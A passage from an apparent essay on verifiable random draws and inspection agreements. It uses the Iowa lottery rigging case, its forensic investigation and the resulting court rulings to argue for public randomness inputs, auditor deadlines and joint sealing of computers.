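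Public inputs would have made the fraud much harder. The lottery computer generated its own random numbers, so outsiders had nothing to recompute. If the rule had combined numbers from several independent parties with a beacon number, any player could have calculated the winning numbers that evening and seen that an altered program's result didn't match. An inspectorate's secret key would still be exposed to this kind of tampering, which is another reason to have several officials contribute to it, some by rolling dice.

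Investigators also needed the machines. Sophos' *forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) reports that the malware used in the Iowa draw deleted itself, and that investigators got the details from a computer used for a 2007 jackpot draw in Wisconsin. According to court documents, examiners who re-created the draws with the hidden algorithm got the same winning numbers.

The Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. Tipton* (2017) considered whether a three-year time limit had barred the charges against Tipton, who had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge. According to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*, the court overturned his first conviction, over a $16.5 million jackpot from 2010, because of unjustified delays in the investigation. An inspection agreement should therefore set a deadline for giving auditors each transcript, perhaps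 30 days after the visit, and have both sides keep the computers they used under joint seal until the auditors have finished.
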